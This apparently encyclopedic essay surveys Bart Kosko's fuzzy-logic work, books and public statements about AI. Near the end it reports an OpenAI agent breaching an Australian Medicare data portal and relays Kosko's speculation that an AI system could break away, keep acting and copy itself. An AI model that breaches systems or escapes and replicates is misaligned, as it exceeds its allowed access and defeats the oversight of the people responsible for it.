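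The British statistician Dennis Lindley held in the 1980s that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty. His main argument relied on scoring people's numbers against what happened, with a penalty equal to the square of each error. If someone gives rain 0.6 and no rain also 0.6, the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Giving each 0.5, as the laws of probability allow, would have reduced the total to 0.50 either way. Numbers that break those laws can therefore guarantee a higher penalty. But the scorer must eventually learn whether it rained, and nobody will ever learn whether the half-eaten apple was "really" an apple. Lindley's argument is strong for clearly defined events that people are unsure about, but it doesn't apply to vague ones.

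*Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics* (1978) had already presented a single basic logic that becomes either Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic or classical probability, depending on which of two incompatible axioms one adds. If A scores one half, for example, "A and A" should also score one half. Not-A scores one half too, but in probability theory "A and not-A" must score zero. A rule that works out "and" from the two scores alone would therefore have to turn the same pair of halves into both one half and zero. Fuzzy logic keeps the simple rule and gives up the zero, while probability theory does the reverse. Since each side can keep its own axiom, it is not surprising that *Fuzziness*, Eklund's 2016 post to a logicians' mailing list, described the debate as one that had never reached a conclusion.

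### Why the controllers worked

William Kahan, Zadeh's colleague at Berkeley, had a different complaint, which he made in a three-minute speech after Zadeh's talk at a computing conference in March 1994. "Fuzzy logic has no scientific content," he said, because it asserts nothing that a test could refute. *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic*, in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, records the exchange. Zadeh answered that classical logic prescribes how people should reason, while fuzzy logic describes how they do, and that a translator isn't responsible for what the speaker says.

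That is a fair defense of a tool, since calculus also makes no testable predictions until someone uses it to describe something like a planet's motion. It is a weaker defense of Kosko's credo that "everything is a matter of degree", because this is a claim about the world. Kosko's best argument for the credo is that even the most precise theories in physics match measurement to a limited number of decimal places, so no factual statement is perfectly accurate. But Kahan's objection holds here, because the statement that a quantity lies between 1.0 and 1.1 can be wholly true even if nobody knows its later digits.

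Zadeh and Kahan continued arguing in the second half of Woehr's interview, *Concluding our conversation with the father of fuzzy logic*. Zadeh said that only fuzzy logic could produce rules for driving through an intersection, because people can't state exact speeds and distances for braking. Kahan thought he could design such a vehicle by using sensors to measure what drivers perceive. Driverless taxis now cross intersections in San Francisco, and their software depends heavily on networks trained on data. Zadeh was wrong that only fuzzy rules would work, though exact rules like Kahan's were not the main method either.

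Zadeh partly anticipated this. He told Kahan about two backgammon programs. Hans Berliner's reached championship quality after Berliner replaced its crisp rules with fuzzy ones. Gerald Tesauro gave his program only the legal moves, and it learned to play just as well on its own. Zadeh admitted that fuzzy logic by itself "can do nothing" when a program has to learn from scratch.

The computer scientist Charles Elkan took the controllers' success more seriously than any other critic. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993), he accepted that the controllers worked and asked which part of fuzzy logic made them work. He first proved that one reasonable-looking version of fuzzy logic allows only two values, true and false, because it requires logically equivalent statements to get the same score. If the air is 0.8 cool, then "cool and not cool" scores 0.2. Classical logic treats that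 statement as equivalent to any other contradiction, such as "2 + 2 = 5", which scores 0. The scores can agree only if every value is 0 or 1.

Zadeh replied in 1994 that fuzzy logic does not accept all the equivalences of classical logic. That reply is sound, and it also defends Kosko's work, because his measure of fuzziness is based on the overlap that Elkan's assumption rules out.

Elkan's other point has lasted better. He found few if any reports of expert systems in real use that reasoned about uncertainty with fuzzy logic. He argued that controllers had avoided its limitations because they were much simpler. The fan controller described earlier reads one temperature and blends two rules, so it never has to carry an uncertain conclusion through a chain of rules. Washing machines and camcorders showed that blending a few rules is good engineering, but they are poor evidence against Aristotle,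 because the averaging works the same way whether or not one thinks truth comes in degrees.

Kosko has since moved toward the probabilists, at least in the mathematics. In a 2023 foreword, which appears on Fearless Books' *Fuzzy Thinking* page, he writes that treating fuzzy rules as a mixture of probability curves brings a "rapprochement between fuzz and probability". In the fan controller example, treating the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at 69 degrees as probabilities gives the fan speed a standard deviation of about 29, because the two rules give different speeds. At 65 degrees only the "cool" rule applies, and the standard deviation falls to zero. A fuzzy system's output can therefore include a measure of confidence, but that measure comes from probability. The half-eaten apple is still a good example of what probability doesn't describe.

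### *Fuzzy Engineering* and *The Fuzzy Future*

*Fuzzy Engineering* (1996) was again written for a technical audience. Roth (1998), in *Fuzzy Logic*, reviewed it for working programmers and warned that it was "not a starter book". The book has 15 chapters of challenging mathematics, homework problems without answers and a disk of demonstration programs without source code. He called the chapter on fuzzy cubes "a tour de force". He was less impressed by the many remedies for rule explosion, which reminded him of a programmers' joke that the hair in a hairy computation can be moved around but not reduced. Roth also counted 11 contributors besides Kosko and thought the cover should have presented Kosko as editor instead of sole author.

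*The Fuzzy Future* (1999) applied the idea of shades of gray to politics, science and digital culture. Kosko proposed bounties for scientific breakthroughs and a tax form on which people could divide at least half of their federal taxes among nine or ten categories. He asked who owns the sea and a person's genome, and argued that smart weapons were making attack easier than defense. The last chapter, about moving minds from brains to chips, gave the paperback its title, *Heaven in a Chip* (2000). Skeptic's announcement lists the two titles as if they were separate books.

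This was the worst received of his popular books. Kirkus Reviews (1999) did not find enough in it to justify throwing out "the binary baby", and the longer version of the review called it "hardly a guide for the perplexed". Publishers Weekly (1999) found it very readable and liked its explanations of neural networks and entropy, but suspected that fuzziness was sometimes an excuse to connect ideas that already had other names. The reviewer gave the example of a square with liberal, conservative, libertarian and populist corners, and asked, "is the idea really Kosko's?" The doubt was justified, since the American libertarian David Nolan had published a similar chart by the early 1970s. The tax form has the same weakness, because a taxpayer can send 30 percent to schools and 20 percent to defense without using fuzzy sets.

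### *Noise*

Viking published *Noise* in August 2006, about six weeks after Kosko's admission to the California bar, and the book draws on both his professions. He defines noise as a signal that someone doesn't like, so one person's noise can be another person's signal. According to the chapter headings in Penguin Random House's *Noise*, noise is a private nuisance when it seriously and unreasonably disturbs people in the use of their own land, and a public nuisance when it seriously disturbs a right that everyone shares. Kosko also counts email spam as a nuisance, which is an argument for extending the law, since private nuisance concerns the use of land.

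Other chapters cover hearing loss, the effects of noise on animals and the physics of noise "colors". True white noise has equal strength at every frequency, however high, so it would need infinite energy and can't exist. Kosko also tells how the actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil patented a way to hide radio signals by hopping between frequencies. The book ends with stochastic resonance and the speculation that the random jostling of molecules helped start life by driving molecular motors.

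*Noise* got better reviews than *The Fuzzy Future*. Kirkus Reviews (2006) called it "heady reading from a polymath popularizer, but exhilarating nonetheless". The sales text for a recent edition drops the "but", which removes the mild warning. Publishers Weekly (2006) thought the book would appeal "mainly to science buffs", because large parts assume some physics and electrical engineering. Mankin (2006) wrote the warmest of the three reviews, calling the book "stimulating" and picking out an estimate that one motorcyclist with a faulty muffler can wake 200,000 people on a night ride through Paris. That review appeared in the magazine of Kosko's own engineering school, so it counts for less than the other two.

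### The novels and the digital editions

Kosko's novel *Nanotime* (1998) is a thriller in which the invention of a new power source leads to a very fast third world war in 2030. SF Encyclopedia's *Kosko, Bart* notes the novel's libertarian slant. His later thriller *Cool Earth* (2020) is about global warming.

Three of the popular books have returned in digital form. In *Books*, a list on his university website, Kosko calls the 2023 *Fuzzy Thinking* a "re-release". Its subtitle has changed from "The New Science of Fuzzy Logic" to "How AI Thinks in Shades of Gray", but the new text on AI appears to be the foreword. There Kosko writes that large neural networks "can hallucinate freely" because users can't tell when such a system is guessing. He proposes questioning a trained network many times, learning fuzzy rules from its answers and using the rules as a readable stand-in for the network.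 He credits the 1993 book with the basic technique, under the name "Data in, Rules out". This could work well for a network with few inputs, but rule explosion makes it doubtful that the rules for a language network could be both faithful and short enough to read. The foreword offers no example.

*Heaven in a Chip* (2025) and *Noise* (2026) appear on the list as second editions, which suggests that Kosko revised them. The sales text on a Goodreads page for *Noise* now says that noise can help generate AI art. Many image generators developed since 2006 do start from random noise and remove it step by step. But the page lists the same length as the original e-book, 272 pages, so any new material on AI may be short.

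## What has Kosko told the public about AI and machine minds?

Kosko has written for newspapers since at least 1995 and has also discussed machines, law and politics in magazines, on websites and on late-night radio. Adam's profile *Bart Kosko* (1996), in IEEE Spectrum, describes him as an "optimistic engineer" who wanted to give machines a higher IQ through his research and his science fiction. In 2007 he argued in Wired that added noise can improve the performance of people as well as machines. Mind Hacks' *Bart Kosko on noise and optimisation* (2007) paired this argument with an older interview about where researchers get ideas. The only sensible answer Kosko had heard was "You vary your input if you want to vary your output."

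Kosko's *Selected Op-Ed Articles*, a list on his university website, includes 13 pieces from 1995 to 2004, 11 of them in the Los Angeles Times. Three concern surveillance and privacy, including one on Carnivore, the FBI's system for monitoring email. Another, "Are Judges Soft on Snooping?", ran on 11 September 2001, hours before opinion swung toward more surveillance. Kosko also wrote about stem cells, cryonics and, four years before he became a lawyer, the courts' treatment of scientific evidence. The New York Times ran "Yes, Candidates, There is a Fuzzy Math" on election day in 2000, after George W. Bush had used "fuzzy math" as an insult in the debates. Editors usually write headlines, so the titles are a better guide to Kosko's topics than to his arguments.

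One of Kosko's arguments survives in outline. In September 2004 he suggested in the Los Angeles Times that the terror threat might be "mostly a big bluff". According to Art Bell Archive's *Dr. Bart Kosko*, he told a radio audience that December that three years without a major attack on American soil were significant negative evidence. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If attacks come at random, the probability of three quiet years is about 5 percent at an average of one attack a year and about 74 percent at one a decade, so the quiet favors the lower rate by about 15 to 1. But new security measures may have caused some of the quiet, and eight years had separated the two attacks on the World Trade Center.

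### The fuzzy tax form

The earliest piece on the list, "The Fuzzy Tax Form", appeared in the Los Angeles Daily News on 17 April 1995, the day federal tax returns were due. In the version in *The Fuzzy Future*, taxpayers could direct at least half of their federal tax. Someone who owed $10,000 might send $3,000 to schools and $2,000 to medical research, and Congress would spend the other $5,000.

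The form draws on fuzzy logic by replacing all-or-none choices with degrees. A voter has to accept or reject a candidate's whole budget, but a taxpayer with this form could support schools to degree 0.6 and research to degree 0.4. The idea is also libertarian because individuals, not legislators, would make the decision, but only mildly so, since nobody's tax bill would fall.

The form might also change spending less than it seems to. Suppose the budget is 100, and Congress wants 40 for defense and 60 for schools. Taxpayers direct 50 of it, putting 30 into defense and 20 into schools. Congress can then put 10 of the remaining 50 into defense and 40 into schools, restoring its preferred split. Taxpayers would change the outcome only if they gave one category more than Congress wanted it to have in total. Their influence would also be proportional to the tax they paid, much as shareholders'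 votes depend on how many shares they own.

### A brain in a sugar cube

Kosko's most easily tested forecast appeared in Wired the same year. He expected that by about 2020 a chip the size of a sugar cube would hold the contents of a human brain, which he put at a billion billion bits, or about 125,000 terabytes.

That was much too early. One of the densest flash memory packages available in 2026, made by the Japanese company Kioxia, stacks 32 chips and holds 8 terabytes. Even if ten of these fitted into a sugar cube, they would hold 80 terabytes, less than a thousandth of Kosko's figure. Closing the gap would take 10 to 11 more doublings, or about 21 years at the traditional pace of one every two years. Kosko now doubts that silicon can keep that pace. In Coast to Coast AM's *AI & Digital Advancements / Bigfoot Insights* (2025), a recap of one of his radio interviews, he says that silicon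 electronics are nearing their physical limits and expects a shift to chips that use light.

He has also changed his prediction of when people will copy their brains. By 2023 he thought people would probably back up their brains within their children's lifetime, and possibly within their own. He had suggested in Coast to Coast AM's *AI & Science of the Future* (2020) that access to stored memories might be pay-as-you-go, and that a lapsed subscription could leave "a big hole in your consciousness".

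However, about 510 of the largest solid-state drives can already hold 125,000 terabytes, and a data center has room for them. The main obstacles, which a bigger chip would not by itself remove, have always been knowing which details of a living brain are relevant, reading them out, and writing a program that would make the stored details behave like a brain again.

Even a perfect copy of a person might not be that person, who could still be sitting in the next chair. In Coast to Coast AM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Kosko proposed avoiding this problem by replacing the brain piece by piece. The person would stay conscious throughout, so "there's no question about suddenly waking up in a chip that's not you."

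This removes the sudden jump, but it assumes that each new piece preserves consciousness, which is the thing in doubt. If the chips did everything the neurons had done, the patient would keep reporting that all was well, whether or not the patient was still conscious. Thomas Hobbes discussed a related old puzzle in 1655. If a crew replaces every plank of a ship and somebody reassembles the old planks, two ships have a claim to be the original. A surgeon who kept the removed neurons alive and reconnected them would raise the same problem.

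### "Machines don't think"

In 2015, Edge.org, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers, asked what they thought about machines that think. Kosko (2015) replied in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* that machines don't think but only "approximate functions". This later essay is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person could move onto a chip and stay conscious, because then a machine that does nothing but arithmetic could think.

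Kosko regards a trained neural network as just a function, something that turns inputs into outputs. A calculator's square-root button is a simple example, turning 9 into 3. The network's function is far more complicated, turning a photograph into the probability that your face is in it.

He then asked how machines learn such functions, and chose the two algorithms he considered most popular. One is k-means clustering, which dates from the 1960s and sorts data into groups. To sort the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 into two groups, the algorithm might start with centers at 1 and 2. The number 1 joins the first group and the other three join the second, whose average, 7, becomes its new center. Now 2 is closer to the first center, so it switches groups. The centers move to 1.5 and 9.5, and after that nothing changes.

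The other algorithm is backpropagation, which learns from examples that come with the right answers. Kosko's "punchline" was that both are special cases of expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure for fitting models to incomplete data. Strictly, k-means is a limiting case of EM, in which each point belongs wholly to one group. The missing data in k-means are the group labels. In backpropagation, the missing data are the states of the hidden neurons, according to the proof from Kosko's own group.

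EM climbs a hill of probability and usually stops at the top of the nearest one, which may not be the highest. For example, k-means can get stuck when it sorts the four corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high into two groups. If it starts with centers at the midpoints of the two long sides, it pairs the top corners together and the bottom corners together, and stays there. The squared distances to the centers then add up to 16, while pairing the two left corners and the two right corners would reduce the total to 1.

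Kosko concluded from this that no thinking occurs, since every step is ordinary statistics, and that recent progress must have come from faster computers, since the algorithms are old. He also thought it improbable that the machines would "suddenly wake up one day" and seize control, since they only add and multiply.

### Old algorithms, new designs

Kosko was right that backpropagation would survive as the basic method of training. It was already decades old in 2015, and it still trains the leading language models. K-means, however, has no comparable role in them.

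His explanation of progress has held up less well. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Earlier language networks usually read a text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another and uses the most relevant ones to interpret each word. This helps the network connect "it" with "cup" in the sentence "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big." Kosko could fairly answer that the transformer is a new kind of function trained by an old algorithm, and that it caught on partly because it makes good use of parallel chips. But faster chips alone would not have produced the design.

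The quantitative evidence is harder to answer. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given level of ability needs only a sixth as much computing one year later. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 36-fold in two years, compared with the doubling Kosko cited for circuits over the same period. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do.

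Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. So Kosko's emphasis on hardware had some basis, and it fitted the years just before 2015 better than the years since. But he kept to it after ChatGPT appeared. According to undated program notes on Vriend van de Show, a Dutch podcast site, he still named faster computers as the real reason AI had accelerated.

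One of his own radio stories suggests otherwise. He recalled a colleague who asked whether anyone would care what a dog had to say if its brain ran much faster, and Kosko doubted that anyone would. If speed alone wouldn't make people listen to a dog, it can't fully explain why they now listen to machines.

The step from "ordinary statistics" to "no thinking" is weaker still. Current systems may well not think, but the fact that they run on arithmetic doesn't show it. Natural selection also climbs hills without thinking, and it produced the human brain. No single neuron thinks when it fires, either. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that plain hill climbing on one level may look like sudden "insight" on another. Kosko quoted this as a warning against being too impressed by machines, but one can equally read it as a suggestion about what human insight is.

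### What a function can do

Calling such machines "only function approximation" reveals almost nothing about what they can do, which is a separate question from whether they think. A rule that turns a mathematical problem into a proof is a function, and so is one that turns the contents of a computer screen into the next keystroke. Kosko's own theorem about fuzzy systems covers every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, so the label excludes very little. The practical limits come from data, computing power and design, and they have loosened considerably since 2015. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on one of its internal models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, LAist reported.

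The label doesn't help in judging risk either. A system that acts on its own outputs can do damage without being conscious, just as a computer virus can. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026). Nobody had to decide whether the agent was thinking to call this a breach, though the prime minister described its direct effects as minor.

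### Warnings on the radio

Kosko had already made much the same point. His usual platform is Coast to Coast AM, an American overnight show that also covers UFOs and life after death. Its website summarizes his appearances, and Coast to Coast AM's *AI and Neural Learning* (2023) includes part of one in his own words. He said it was "entirely possible" for a system to break off on its own. It might not be conscious in a sense that would satisfy a psychologist, he said, but it could keep acting and copying itself, and he saw no easy way to deal with that.

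Kosko was much more worried here than in the Edge essay, and his details were loose. He spoke of billions of copies in a couple of seconds. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so a billion copies would fill about four million of the largest drives. A small program could spread much faster, but he was discussing large systems.

Kosko worried more about subtle corruption, which he called "digital delirium". His example was GPS. Because of relativity, the clocks on the satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, and engineers must correct for this. Light travels about 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so the uncorrected error would reach roughly 11 kilometers in a day. He argued that a clever attacker would shift the correction by a few decimal places rather than shut the system down. An error of a tenth of a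 millionth of a second would misplace a ship by some 30 meters, and might go unnoticed for a long time unless there was a backup to compare against.

He wanted the same for AI, since nobody knows what a network has forgotten when it learns something new. A saved copy would help, because developers can put the same questions to the old and new versions of a model. But unlike two clocks, which should agree, two versions of a language model may differ because the new one is better, so the comparison would show that something had changed but not which answer to trust.

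According to Coast to Coast AM's *AI & Neural Learning* (2023), he complained in the same interview that a language model doesn't state its confidence in an answer "and it really can't". The complaint was fair for the chatbots of the time, which often sounded certain when they were wrong. But "can't" goes too far, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word. It is difficult, though, to turn those probabilities into a reliable probability that a whole answer is true.

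As a lawyer, Kosko expected courts to eventually admit such systems much as they admit expert witnesses, after disputes over each one's reliability. In 2025 a federal judiciary committee published a draft rule that would similarly hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony. Kosko also feared that people would treat the systems' answers as "digital gospel" once error rates fell.

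By August 2025 he sounded calmer. According to Coast to Coast AM's summary of the conversation, Kosko was asked about the warning by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI could wipe out humanity, and he thought it unlikely. He saw the real dangers as cyberwarfare and misuse by bad actors, and pointed to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. This is consistent with what he said in 2023, since an event can be possible but unlikely. But the dangers he named don't include accidents like the Medicare breach, which the agent's own conduct caused.

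On New Year's Day, in Coast to Coast AM's *AI* (2026), he again described conversational AI as pattern recognition without understanding, which predicts language with "stupid accuracy". He still expected teams of AI agents to offer personal tutoring, legal help and accounting to people who could not otherwise afford an expert, though he said they might also overwhelm the courts with automated lawsuits. He discussed who is liable when a chatbot allegedly encourages a suicide, and how hard it is to give a system moral limits without building in someone's bias.

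Kosko returned to the show on 14 September 2026 to discuss the controversy over AI and its potential risks to humanity. The short notice in Coast to Coast AM's *AI Advancements & Controversies* (2026) does not state his position, so the August 2025 interview remains the clearest guide to how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.
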